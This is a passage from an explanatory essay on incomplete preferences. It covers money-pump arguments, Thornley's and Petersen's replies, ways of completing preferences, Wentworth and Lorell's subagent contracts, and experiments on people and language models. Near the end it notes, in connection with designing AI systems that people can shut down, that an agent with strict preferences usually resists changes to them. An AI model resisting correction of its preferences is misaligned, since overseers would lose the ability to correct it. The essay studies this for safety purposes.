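The premise about past choices is the most controversial. At offer 4, someone could refuse C because they have already turned down C+. Gustafsson replies that C+ is no longer available, so its loss should not affect the choice. He considers and rejects several ways an agent might stick to a plan. For example, an agent might follow a plan against its present preferences, which he thinks is irrational, or change its preferences to fit the plan, which he takes to suggest that something was wrong with the original ones.

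In the more modest version, which fits incomplete preferences best, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. Gustafsson accepts that if rationality required this, his argument for completeness would fail. But he sees nothing irrational about deviating when the agent has no preference either way. The only reason to exclude C from the plan was that C+ was available, and C+ is no longer available at offer 4.

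### Thornley's reply

The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the argument in 2023, as part of a broader criticism of "coherence arguments" in AI safety. These arguments cite theorems supposedly showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley argued that none of the cited theorems shows that failing to maximise expected utility carries this risk.

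Completeness is an axiom of both the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem, and neither theorem is about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but this restricts only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that preferences must be complete, but they depend on premises that one can reject.

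Thornley rejects the assumption that past choices do not matter. He describes an agent that never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. In the two-offer pump, an agent that exchanges A+ for C then refuses A. In the four-offer pump, it refuses C at the last offer because it has turned down C+, and refuses A at the second because it has turned down A+. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to C+ or A++. C+ is not worse than A+, and A++ is better, so the cautious reasoning that made the agent pay now favours refusing the first offer.

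This policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the trades in advance and it uses backward induction. Suppose the agent turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. The policy would conflict with the agent's preferences if it ruled out Y for being worse than X, leaving only Z, and Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. Since both options would be worse than X, an agent using backward induction would not have turned X down.

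Without foresight, the agent might turn down X and then find that everything left is worse. Thornley argues that we can blame such losses on the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences. This is a good defence of the preferences' rationality, but it is weaker as a prediction about artificial agents, which may often face trades they did not expect. Thornley later became less confident in assuming that such agents know their trades in advance.

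Thornley's reply and Gustafsson's argument partly address different questions. Gustafsson asks whether rationality requires complete preferences, while Thornley asks whether capable agents will have them. For Thornley's purposes, rationality need not require the agent to refuse C at offer 4, as long as the agent is permitted to refuse it, does so reliably and knows this about itself. Gustafsson's rule would still require an agent to keep A+ in the two-offer pump even if the agent were certain that it would stop at C. This seems too strict, because for such an agent the first exchange is simply a choice between A+ and C. The sunk-cost objection also has less force here than usual, since the agent uses the past only to choose between options it does not rank.

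### Objections to the reply

One critic argued that money pumps can justify the assumptions of the complete class theorem. A policy specifies an action for each observation the agent might make. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the possible circumstances. To justify transitivity, the critic proposed charging an agent with cyclic preferences a penny for each trade around the cycle. To justify completeness, the critic proposed trading options between which the agent had no preference, in whichever direction completed a money pump, on the grounds that the agent should not object.

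Thornley answered that the first money pump rules out only cyclic preferences, which is not enough to establish transitivity, and that his policy blocks the second. The proof of the theorem requires completeness because it represents each policy by a list of utilities, one for each circumstance, and an agent with incomplete preferences has no single utility function from which to derive them.

The critic then asked for a concrete example of behaviour that is incoherent but not dominated. The critic also suggested that Thornley's examples were like a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that one can represent a rock as indifferent between all options, so its preferences can count as complete. An agent with gaps in its preferences can be arbitrarily capable and still prefer A+ to A.

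Suppose an agent choosing between the careers picks A+ over A, C over A+, and A over C in three unrelated situations. No utility function fits these choices, since it would need u(C) ≥ u(A+) > u(A) ≥ u(C). Yet the agent lost nothing, because A+ was unavailable when it chose A over C, and it would have refused A if it had just given up A+.

The critic has a point about single situations. If the available plans include all mixtures of one another, the result about the two choice rules applies to plans as well as to lotteries. Any undominated plan is then best under some utility function, at least for preferences of the kind Evren studies. So an observer who sees the agent carry out one plan can always find a utility function that fits its behaviour. The observer can detect gaps in the agent's preferences only when the agent makes choices on different occasions that no single function fits.

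Another objection was that an agent with incomplete preferences may pass up free gains and so end up with a dominated outcome, even if nobody takes anything from it. A defender of incomplete preferences replied that an agent that cannot compare an apple with a banana could still accept a banana plus $10,000 for its apple. It only has a range of prices at which it would trade in neither direction, like the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices.

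Another critic observed that Thornley's agent gives up one axiom but needs foresight, knowledge of the trades and a special policy to avoid dominated strategies. Thornley accepted this but disagreed that such agents must be almost the same as utility maximisers, because they can have any number of gaps in their preferences and still avoid dominated strategies.

### Petersen's result

Read literally, Thornley's policy depends only on which options the agent has already turned down, which can leave a loophole in the four-offer pump. Suppose the agent is certain it would take C+ if it reached offer 3. At offer 1, it then sees a choice between A+ and C+. It hasn't turned anything down yet, so it may take A+, even though refusing all four offers would keep A++. To close the loophole, the agent has to compare whole plans.

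The economist Sami Petersen developed a rule of this kind in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), partly to defend Thornley's proposal for using gaps to design AI systems that people can shut down. The journal *Theory and Decision* later accepted Petersen's paper on the subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*.

The rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two parts. First, the agent discards every available plan that is worse than another, and then any plan tied with a discarded one. Second, among the plans that remain, it does not choose one that was worse than another such plan at an earlier point. In the four-offer pump, the possible results are A++, A+, A, C+ and C. Only A++ and C+ survive the first part, so the agent refuses the first two offers and may then either take C+ or continue to A++. In the two-offer pump, an agent that has moved from A+ to C no longer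 has an option it prefers to A, but the second part excludes A because A+ was better at the start.

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if its preferences never permit it to accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. An invulnerable agent is both. Every opportunistic agent is also unexploitable, so an agent is invulnerable if and only if it is opportunistic.

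The proofs assume only that no cycle of the agent's weak preferences contains a strict one, a condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. They do not require transitivity. Preferences that meet this condition can always be extended to a complete and transitive ranking. The results depend on how the agent plans. In the table, "strong maximality" means the first part of the rule on its own.

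| How the agent plans | Rule | What Petersen proves |
|---|---|---|
| Considers one choice at a time | strong maximality | unexploitable when there is no uncertainty |
| Picks a plan at each point without predicting whether it will keep to it | full rule | invulnerable without uncertainty, and also with it if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards |
| Predicts its later choices | strong maximality | not always opportunistic |
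| Predicts its later choices | full rule | invulnerable with or without uncertainty |

An agent that predicts its later choices needs a way to handle choices between unranked options, where ordinary backward induction gives no answer. Petersen uses a "splitting" procedure, in which the agent solves the problem separately for each option it might choose at that point and then compares the solutions. An agent that sticks to its initial plan whatever happens is also invulnerable, but it may have to act against its later preferences, which Dynamic Strong Maximality never requires.

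The results assume that the agent's preferences stay the same, that its probabilities are precise and that it knows the structure of a finite decision problem. If it does not know that further choices are coming, it can end up with something worse than it could have had. For example, it might choose A over C and then discover that choosing C would also have given it the option of A+. Completeness would not prevent this mistake, because an agent that was indifferent between A and C could also make it.

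The result shows that incomplete preferences do not force an agent to follow dominated strategies, but it leaves open whether such agents will use this rule. The rule's second part also depends on past alternatives, so Gustafsson's objection applies to anyone who claims that rationality requires it. The opposing essay *Why Not Subagents?* concerns agents that could gain by making contracts that complete their preferences.

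Remembering past alternatives can also make decisions harder to compute. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, considers agents that depart from expected utility and let their choices depend on other parts of the decision tree. Such agents can't use dynamic programming, the standard method of solving each later part of a problem separately and working backwards. Jaffray proposes ways for an agent's successive selves to cooperate that prevent money pumps and are still practical to compute, so the need for memory doesn't make these agents impossible to build.

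### Which other axioms depend on completeness

Thornley also claimed that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms fail without completeness. This is true of the full-strength axioms, but weaker versions of transitivity and independence can be supported by money pumps that do not assume completeness.

Suppose an agent prefers p to q, q to r, and r to p. It holds p, and a trader offers to leave it alone with p for a penny. If it refuses, the trader offers to swap p for q, and if it refuses again, to swap p for r. The agent would accept the last offer because it prefers r to p. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between q and r, and would take q. So at the first offer, it is choosing between q and p minus a penny. If the penny matters little enough, the agent prefers to pay, although it could have kept p for free by refusing every offer. Thornley's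 policy does not help, because these preferences have no gaps and the agent could avoid the loss only by acting against a preference. Gustafsson extends the argument to weak cycles that contain a strict preference, again without using completeness. Ruling out these cycles is exactly the consistency condition that Petersen's proofs require.

Full transitivity is different, because an agent can violate it by having a gap. Suppose it prefers p to q and q to r but does not rank p against r. During the exchange with Thornley, one participant suggested offering the agent a choice between p and r. If it took r, the trader would sell it q for a penny and then p for another. An agent with foresight knows that choosing r leads to p minus two pennies, so it takes p. The participant then added a one-penny charge for choosing p at the start. The agent would in effect pay to avoid the extra options, since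 it might have taken r in a plain choice between p and r. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but the agent does not follow a dominated strategy in either version.

Independence similarly has a weak form and a strong one. The weak form forbids an agent that prefers A+ to A from also preferring a toss between A and C to a toss between A+ and C. Suppose an agent has both preferences and holds the toss between A and C. A trader plans to offer A+ in exchange for A if the coin lands on A, but will drop the plan for a small fee. The agent knows it would accept the trade, so refusing to pay would in effect give it the toss between A+ and C, which it likes less. It therefore pays the fee to prevent a trade that would have given it something it prefers to A.

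A related pump exploits an agent that makes the common choices in the Allais problem. Suppose the agent holds an even chance of Safe 2 or Risky 1, and would pay $2 to exchange Safe 2 for Risky 2 or Risky 1 for Safe 1. Whichever lottery the agent gets, the trader will offer the exchange it wants. The exchanges leave the agent's overall chances unchanged at 5 per cent for $5 million, 50 per cent for $1 million and 45 per cent for nothing. An agent that foresees this will pay $1 at the start to prevent the exchanges, although it could have refused every offer for free. The argument assumes that past choices do not matter, but it does not require complete preferences. An agent that kept its original lottery by sticking to a plan would have to act against its later preferences.

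The stronger forms of independence need completeness because a mixture can create or remove a gap.

| Condition | Does Gustafsson's argument use completeness? | Violation that completeness rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No cycle of weak preferences containing a strict one | no | none |
| Transitivity | yes | p above q and q above r, with p and r unranked |
| Mixing never reverses a strict preference | no | none |
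| Mixing preserves every strict preference | yes | p above q, with their mixtures unranked |
| Two-way independence | yes | a tie or a gap between p and q, where their mixtures are unranked in the first case or ranked in the second |

Gustafsson's argument for continuity also depends on completeness, and he calls it only "almost a money-pump argument". It shows that some agents would pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of something better. Such an agent might still get something for its money, because the trader takes a very small risk of having to provide the better outcome.

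The order in which one defends the axioms therefore matters. Gustafsson argues for completeness first and uses it to defend full transitivity, the stronger forms of independence and continuity. Someone who rejects his argument for completeness cannot simply reuse his arguments for the other axioms. For example, the multi-utility theorem assumes transitivity and two-way independence, but without completeness his money pumps establish only weaker versions of both.

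Other arguments can fill part of the gap. Stochastic dominance has separate support, and the fact that only one branch of a lottery happens still supports independence. But Lederman's theory leaves some lotteries unranked where two-way independence requires a tie, and completeness is the only premise in Gustafsson's argument that rules out leaving them unranked. A defender of two-way independence for incomplete preferences therefore has to explain why an agent should give up Negative Dominance without appealing to money pumps.

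## Ways to complete incomplete preferences

An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid money pumps by planning ahead, but it may still need a complete ranking, for instance to instruct someone who will choose on its behalf. Filling the gaps between outcomes is always possible, but it usually involves arbitrary choices, and constructing a vNM utility function involves more.

### From a partial order to a total one

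If an agent does not rank x against y and we place x above y, transitivity requires us to place everything at least as good as x above everything at most as good as y.

These additions never contradict a preference the agent already has. Suppose the agent preferred a to b, and the additions placed b above a. Then y ≽ a ≻ b ≽ x, which would give y ≽ x, but x and y were unranked. We can therefore keep filling gaps, and with finitely many outcomes we eventually fill them all. Quah and Tang trace results of this kind to a 1930 paper by Edward Szpilrajn.

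The result depends on how we fill each gap. The careers have five completions, because C can go above A+, level with it, between A+ and A, level with A, or below A. Two separate chains of three outcomes each have 20 completions even without ties. An agent ranks x at least as high as y exactly when every completion does, since an unranked pair can go either way. So the completions together carry the same information as the partial order, but each one adds preferences the agent did not have.

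A total order also leaves the utilities open, as we saw with u(C).

### Evenly spaced utilities

One way to assign utilities to partially ranked outcomes is to space them evenly. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed this in 2019 as part of a plan for building a person's utility function from their partial preferences. In the simplest case, the outcomes form separate chains, each fully ranked, with no rankings between chains. The method places neighbours in a chain two units apart and centres each chain on zero, so a chain of two outcomes gets −1 and 1, and a chain of three gets −2, 0 and 2. An outcome ranked against nothing else gets 0. If the ranking branches, the steps between neighbours cannot always be equal, so the method keeps their average at two and minimises the sum of their squares.

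The following table applies this to the careers, with up to three raises for the lawyer.

| Careers considered | A | A+ | A++ | A+++ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to one raise | −1 | 1 | | | 0 |
| up to two raises | −2 | 0 | 2 | | 0 |
| up to three raises | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

A+ is better than C in the first row, tied with it in the second and worse in the third. The ranking changes only because we described more legal careers. The person's view of A+ and C has not changed, and nobody has offered the person the extra raises.

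Spacing has the same effect on lotteries. If the only outcomes are W, M and B, ranked from worst to best, equal spacing sets u(M) at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A lottery that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an expected utility of 0.55, which is higher than the 0.5 of a fair toss between W and B. If we add a fourth outcome between M and B, u(M) falls to a third and the lottery's expected utility falls to about 0.47, so the toss ranks higher, although neither option can yield the new outcome. Equal spacing can also contradict a person's stated preferences about risk. Someone who prefers a 40 per cent chance of B, with W otherwise, to a sure M has a u(M) below 0.4, but with three outcomes equal spacing sets it at 0.5.

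Armstrong answered a similar objection by saying that each partial preference should represent one simple comparison in a person's mind, such as "more people smiling is better". Very weak preferences would then form a separate partial preference with a small weight. In the careers example, a trivial raise would no longer count as much as a large one, but someone still has to choose the weights.

Armstrong soon replaced the method. *Toy model piece #4* describes the earlier minimisation procedure as complicated and instead assigns utility differences only within a chain, with a separate scale for each chain. It adds that extending these differences to one utility function over everything does not work when we combine several partial preferences. In the career example, the new version gives a utility difference between A and A+ but none between either of them and C, so the person's preferences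 remain incomplete.

### Choosing weights

If a set of utility functions represents the agent's preferences over lotteries, the simplest way to complete them is to take a weighted average of the functions. In the earlier example, the careers had utilities of (1, 0) for A, (1.1, 0.1) for A+ and (0, 1) for C. If w is the weight on the first number, A scores w, A+ scores w + 0.1, and C scores 1 − w. Music (C) ranks first if w is below 0.45, last if w is above 0.5, and between the two legal careers otherwise. Any w strictly between 0 and 1 keeps all the person's strict preferences, and the ranking satisfies independence because an average of linear functions is linear.

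Only weighted sums of the two utility functions give completions that satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose a vNM utility function v agrees with every preference the person has. Adding v to the set changes none of those preferences, because v ranks lotteries the same way as the other two functions whenever those two agree. By the uniqueness result for sets of utilities, v must be a weighted sum of the two functions, plus a constant.

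Equal weights depend on the functions' arbitrary units, so they aren't neutral. Multiplying the second function by 100 leaves the incomplete preferences unchanged, but under equal weights A and C go from a tie to scores of 0.5 and 50.

### Ranking by the worst case

A cautious agent might instead score each lottery by its lowest expected utility under any function in the set.

| Option | First utility | Second utility | Lowest |
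|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A+ | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Orchestra job | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Even chance of A or C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The lowest scores are ordinary numbers, so they give a complete and transitive ranking of the lotteries. But they are not linear. A and C both score 0, so independence requires their even mixture to score 0 too, but it scores 0.5. Ranking by lowest score also puts the orchestra job above both A and C, which, as we saw, no weighted average of the two functions does.

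The person can keep linearity if they leave their preferences incomplete. If they complete them, they can keep linearity only by committing to particular weights. The worst-case rule avoids that commitment, so it completes the preferences but gives up linearity.

The rule can tie options that the incomplete preferences rank. A legal career with utilities of (2, 0) would be strictly better than A, but both would score 0, so the agent has to break such ties to get a true completion. The scores also depend on where each function has its zero. If we add 1 to all the second utilities, the incomplete preferences stay the same, but A's score becomes 1 while C's remains 0. The agent must therefore put the functions on a common scale before applying the rule.

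Money provides a natural common scale for comparing a gamble's value under different utility functions. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that is exactly as good as the gamble under a given utility function. In cautious expected utility, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues introduced in 2015, an agent ranks each gamble by its lowest certainty equivalent across a set of utility functions.

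Suppose an agent's set contains two utility functions, the amount of money and its square root. A fair toss for $100 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of $50 under the first and $25 under the second. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) keeps both ends of this range, but a cautious agent uses only the $25 and so takes a sure $30 over the toss. Multiplying the square root by 20 leaves the certainty equivalents, and therefore this choice, unchanged. An agent who compared the lowest expected utilities instead would switch from the sure $30 to the toss, because after the multiplication the toss scores 50 and the sure $30 scores 30.

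Cautious scoring does not always violate independence. In the money example, the square root function gives every gamble its lowest certainty equivalent, so the agent maximises expected utility under that function. Worst-case scoring works the same way for the person whose u(M) lies between 0.3 and 0.6, because every lottery over W, M and B has its lowest expected utility when u(M) is 0.3. Linearity fails only if different functions give different lotteries their lowest scores, as with A and C.

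The cautious form also restricts an agent very little unless every member of the set is an expected utility function. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) allows the members to be any preferences that favour more money and give each lottery a certainty equivalent, so every preference of that type has a cautious representation.

One argument for the worst-case rule assumes that an agent takes a sure option if it cannot establish that an uncertain one is at least as good. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* applies this principle to an agent whose probabilities are imprecise. According to *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020), this is the step that turns incomplete preferences based on a set of probabilities into a complete worst-case ranking. The principle seems sensible for an investor choosing between a bond and an obscure fund, but it is harder to apply to a choice between careers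 in law and music, because neither is the safe choice.

### What each rule gives up

The earlier rule, which accepts p over q if at least one utility function supports it, also completes the preferences. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) studies the corresponding rules for sets of probabilities, and the same contrasts hold for sets of utilities.

| p is at least as good as q when | Complete | Transitive | Independence |
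|---|---|---|---|
| every function supports it | no | yes | yes |
| at least one function supports it | yes | no | yes |
| p's lowest score is at least as high as q's | yes | yes | no |
| a fixed weighted average supports it | yes | yes | yes |

The "no" entries describe the general case, and some sets are exceptions. There are also intermediate rules. Nakamura and Yanagita weaken transitivity so that it applies only to comparisons between options with known probabilities. If one such option is at least as good as an option with uncertain probabilities, which is at least as good as a second option with known probabilities, then the first must be at least as good as the second. Within the class of preferences they study, an agent can satisfy this condition, completeness and independence without settling on a single probability distribution.

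For worst-case rankings, convexity takes the place of independence. A preference is convex if p ≽ q implies that every mixture of p and q is at least as good as q. Mixing can therefore help, as it does with A and C, but a mixture is never worse than both of its parts. Quah and Tang determine when partial information about someone's preferences has a convex completion. Their test uses the fact that every finite menu has a worst option under such a completion.

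1. Take all mixtures of the options on the menu. Under a convex completion, each is at least as good as the worst option.
2. Add everything that the person is known to find at least as good as one of these mixtures, then mix again, and continue in this way. Everything in the resulting collection is still at least as good as the worst option.
3. Check that some option on the menu is not known to be strictly better than anything in the collection. Otherwise, no option could be the worst.

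A convex completion exists exactly when every finite menu passes. Suppose the person has the utilities in the table of careers and chooses the orchestra job over both A and C. No linear completion fits these choices, but a convex one does. If the person instead chose each of A and C over the toss between them, the menu of A and C would fail, because both options would be strictly better than a mixture of the two.

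When a person's choices involve finitely many options, an observer needs to check at most as many menus as there are options known to be strictly better than another option. The observer can therefore test whether the choices fit a cautious way of completing the person's incomplete preferences, even if they are inconsistent with expected utility.

### A committee with vetoes

So far we have completed the preferences from outside, but some writers argue that agents will complete their own. Their argument relies on treating incomplete preferences as a committee. In *Why Subagents* (2019), John Wentworth gives each member a complete ranking and a veto over any move from one option to another. If there are finitely many outcomes and the preferences contain no cycles, finitely many members are enough. The careers example needs two members, one who ranks C below both legal careers and one who ranks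 it above them.

This resembles a multi-utility representation, with the extra assumption that the agent keeps what it has when the members disagree. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, where traders exchange goods only if both sides gain. Two markets with the same traders can reach different results if wealth was distributed differently along the way, and no trader will give wealth away to switch between them. Wentworth concluded that a system can avoid exploitation without maximising a single utility function.

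The essay covers only sure outcomes and leaves uncertainty as an open problem. The multi-utility theorem gives a committee of utility functions for lotteries with known probabilities if the preferences satisfy its axioms, but it doesn't explain why an agent's choices would follow the veto rule.

### The contract argument

Wentworth changed his mind in 2023. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell, argues that the members of such a committee will make contracts that complete its preferences. In its example, two members, David and John, share a pizza and have the following utilities.

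| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive a few random offers to replace their current pizza and accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they may never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Before the offers arrive, they could agree to give up their vetoes.

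Suppose the agreement moves 0.2 of probability from mushroom to anchovy and 0.2 from anchovy to pepperoni.

- David gains 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 from the first move and loses 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 from the second.
- John loses 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 from the first move and gains 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 from the second.

Each gains 0.2 overall. The chance of anchovy stays the same, and the net effect is to replace mushroom with pepperoni.

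The agreement can fail if the moves are unequal. If it moved only 0.1 from mushroom to anchovy but 0.3 from anchovy to pepperoni, David would lose 0.1 overall and refuse to sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having one member give up his veto for certain and the other give up his with a probability that keeps the total chance of anchovy unchanged. They argue that such a contract is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and ranks neither against a third, which is the pattern in the sweetening test. An agent without this pattern can treat its remaining gaps as ties, so a utility function fits its preferences. They conclude that contracts push an agent towards maximising utility.

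Both members would welcome moving probability from mushroom to pepperoni under any utilities with the same order, because the move is an improvement by stochastic dominance. But the essay's final step only ranks the pizzas and uses each one's position as its utility. When both members give up their vetoes, the order is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. These positions form an ordinal utility function, which does not rank lotteries.

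Linearity follows from two assumptions, that the members judge contracts by expected utility and that they can choose any mixture of the available contracts. Under these assumptions, a contract must maximise some weighted sum of the members' utilities if no alternative is better for both. Let d be David's weight and 1 − d John's. The weighted sum is 2 − d for mushroom, 1 + 2d for anchovy and 3 − d for pepperoni. The order above holds for any d between 1/3 and 2/3, but the group's attitude to risk varies widely within that range. At equal weights, anchovy is as good as a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of pepperoni and mushroom otherwise. If d is 0.6, it is as good as one with an 80 per cent chance of pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell leave the choice between undominated contracts to bargaining, so the argument does not determine which vNM utility function the agent ends up with.

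### Do the members agree, and do they look ahead?

One problem Wentworth and Lorell list with their own argument is that the members may expect different offers. Suppose David expects the agreement to move 0.1 from mushroom to anchovy and 0.3 from anchovy to pepperoni, while John expects the reverse. Each then expects to lose 0.1, and lowering the probabilities with which they give up their vetoes does not help. The members might still gain by betting on their disagreement, but that would be a different contract.

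Another problem is that a pizza can be valuable because it can be traded for something else later. If vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, David and John should want mushroom more than they would based on their utilities alone. This extra value changes over time and as they learn more about future offers, so they might need to agree on a policy for all circumstances instead of a fixed ranking.

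A deeper problem is that the members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this can be realistic if something other than the agent sets its preferences in advance. A designer, evolution or a training process could account for future effects that the agent ignores.

Thornley's main objection is to the same assumption. The veto rule is only one way to act on incomplete preferences, and it considers each trade separately. An agent could instead compare whole plans, much as Petersen's rule requires. If it has mushroom and knows it can trade for anchovy and then for pepperoni, it will not settle for mushroom, even without a contract. If it does not foresee the second trade, it will miss the pepperoni, but it won't know what it missed and so has no reason to change its preferences.

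Wentworth answered that even a far-sighted agent often doesn't know which trades it will be offered. Thornley replied by treating the uncertain offers as a lottery. Suppose the agent can trade mushroom for anchovy now, and there is a probability q that it will later be offered pepperoni for the anchovy. If it would accept that offer, the first trade gives it pepperoni with probability q and anchovy otherwise. Compared with keeping the mushroom, this lottery is better for David at any q, and at least as good for John if q is 0.5 or more. Below 0.5 the agent does not rank the two options, so keeping the mushroom is not a mistake by its own standards.

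A far-sighted agent still has to coordinate its choices. Suppose it is equally likely to face a choice between A and C or a choice between A+ and C, and it plans for both. Taking A in the first case and C in the second gives an even chance of A or C. Taking C in the first and A+ in the second gives an even chance of C or A+, which is better. The other two plans are never to take C and always to take C, and neither is worse than any alternative. The three remaining plans correspond to complete rankings that put C between A and A+, below A, and above A+, respectively. So within any one of these plans, the agent acts as though it had completed its preferences, which is much of what Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show. But nothing determines which of the three plans it chooses, and it can follow a different ranking in an unrelated problem.

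In the remaining case, the designer is far-sighted and the agent is short-sighted. A contract can help here, but not always. For example, the agent might face a choice between A and C in one of two equally likely situations. In the first, choosing C would later bring an offer of A+. In the second, choosing A would later bring an offer of C+. If the agent takes A with probability p, its chance of ending up with something worse than it could have had is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for any p. The designer therefore can't reduce that chance by giving the agent a preference unless one situation is more likely than the other. A designer who has some use for the gaps in the agent's preferences can also leave them in place.

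### Does the agent itself want the contract?

Petersen questioned whether gains for the members are the right test. A market has real traders who can negotiate, but a person choosing between law and music may have no inner members. Petersen therefore asked for a commitment that the agent strictly prefers to what it would otherwise do.

The answer depends on what the agent would otherwise do. If it would follow the veto rule, the pizza contract passes this test, because the contract moves probability from mushroom to pepperoni and the agent as a whole prefers pepperoni. The contract adds nothing if the agent would follow Petersen's own rule, which already discards every plan that is worse than another. The argument is therefore a good reason to replace the veto rule, but a new set of preferences is only one possible replacement.

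An agent that plans in this way would not give anything up to complete its preferences, but it has no clear reason to keep them incomplete either. Thornley acknowledges this as a serious limitation. An agent that prefers x to y will usually resist a change that would make it prefer y, because it would then choose what it now regards as worse. If it has no preference between x and y, it may not resist acquiring one, because it would then choose an option that it does not now regard as worse.

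## Evidence of incomplete preferences in people and language models

Whether agents would complete their preferences matters only if those preferences have gaps. Gaps are hard to observe because an agent that must choose will choose something, whether or not it has a preference.

### What a forced choice cannot show

Suppose an agent chooses between a career in law (A) and one in music (C) a hundred times and picks each about fifty times. It may be indifferent, it may have no ranking and pick arbitrarily, or it may slightly prefer one career but often make mistakes.

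Reliable choices don't prove a preference either. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve language models to choose between options A and B when both were the same investment portfolio. Nine of the models put, on average, more than 95 per cent of the probability on one label. An observer who saw only the answers would have recorded a firm preference between identical things. When the options differ, swapping their order corrects for this bias, but a model that always answers "A" then chooses each option half the time, which again has three explanations.

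The sweetening test can distinguish a preference gap from indifference if the agent's mistakes follow a regular pattern. Suppose the agent chooses A+, a slightly improved version of A, over A nine times in ten and splits evenly between A and C. If its mistakes depend only on the difference in value between two options, it should also choose A+ over C about nine times in ten. If it still splits evenly between A+ and C, it either has a preference gap or makes more mistakes when comparing A+ with C than with A.

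Another method lets the agent ask for a coin toss to decide between two options. An expected utility maximiser with even a slight preference has no reason to ask for one. But an indifferent agent may accept a toss, and an agent that ranks lotteries by their worst case may strictly prefer it, as we saw with A and C. So choosing randomly, which some designers train agents to do, does not by itself prove that an agent's preferences are incomplete.

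A third method lets people defer the decision. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reviews several such experiments. In one, Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that people who had to choose did so less consistently than people who could defer, and took this as evidence of incompleteness. Halevy and colleagues object that people may also defer to keep their options open or learn more, or because their preferences are changing.

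### Bets on the larger shape

In their own experiment, Halevy and colleagues use randomising as evidence of incomplete preferences, but they try to rule out the other reasons people randomise. In each of twelve rounds, 218 students at the University of Toronto saw two shapes and could bet on which was larger. One question from one round determined whether they won 30 Canadian dollars. Everyone wants the prize, so any gap in their preferences must come from their beliefs about the shapes.

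Each round had three questions. Each of the first two compared a bet on one shape with lotteries for the same prize, at every chance of winning from 0 to 100 per cent. Subjects marked a range of chances. They would get the lottery if its chance of winning was above the range, the bet if it was below, and a coin toss between the two if it was inside. They could shrink the range to a single number. In the third question, they chose one of the two bets or mixed them in any proportion.

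An expected utility maximiser gives one number for each shape. The two numbers add up to 100 per cent, and the maximiser mixes the bets only if both are 50. Someone with complete but convex preferences might mark wider ranges, because mixing can appeal to them. But even convex preferences rule out some answers. Suppose a subject marks 45 to 55 per cent for both shapes.

1. Offered a lottery with a 55 per cent chance, the subject chose a toss between that lottery and the bet on the left shape. If their preferences are complete, the toss is at least as good as the lottery. The same holds for the right shape.
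2. By convexity, an even mixture of the two tosses is also at least as good as the lottery.
3. This mixture runs the lottery half the time and otherwise bets on left or right with equal chances. One of the two bets must win, so the overall chance of winning is 0.5 × 55 + 0.5 × 50 = 52.5 per cent.
4. The subject would therefore find a 52.5 per cent chance of the prize at least as good as a 55 per cent chance, which is absurd.

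Step 1 fails for someone who does not rank the bet against the lottery, because choosing the bet shows only that they do not prefer the lottery.

| Answers in a round | Share of all rounds |
|---|---|
| Single numbers, consistent with expected utility | 52.9% |
| Single numbers, not consistent with expected utility | 6.4% |
| At least one range, consistent with complete and convex preferences | 23.2% |
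| At least one range, not consistent with complete and convex preferences | 17.5% |

Most subjects gave more than one kind of answer. Only 25 subjects were consistent with expected utility in every round, while 73 per cent violated the conditions for complete and convex preferences at least once. Three rounds were easy checks of whether subjects understood the task, and 62 per cent of the 114 who passed all three still violated the conditions in at least one other round. Subjects also spent longer on the rounds in which they violated the conditions, so haste is unlikely to explain the violations.

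Two of the rounds provide the most direct evidence that a gap differs from a tie. One round showed two squares, and the other showed two rectangles with almost exactly the same areas as the squares. A person can compare squares by side length alone, but has to combine two lengths to compare rectangles.

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Bet correctly | 58.1% | 55.3% |
| Gave 50 per cent for both bets | 50% | 18% |
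| Marked at least one range | 32% | 54% |
| Violated the conditions for complete and convex preferences | 19% | 28% |
| Median response time | 38.7 seconds | 48.4 seconds |

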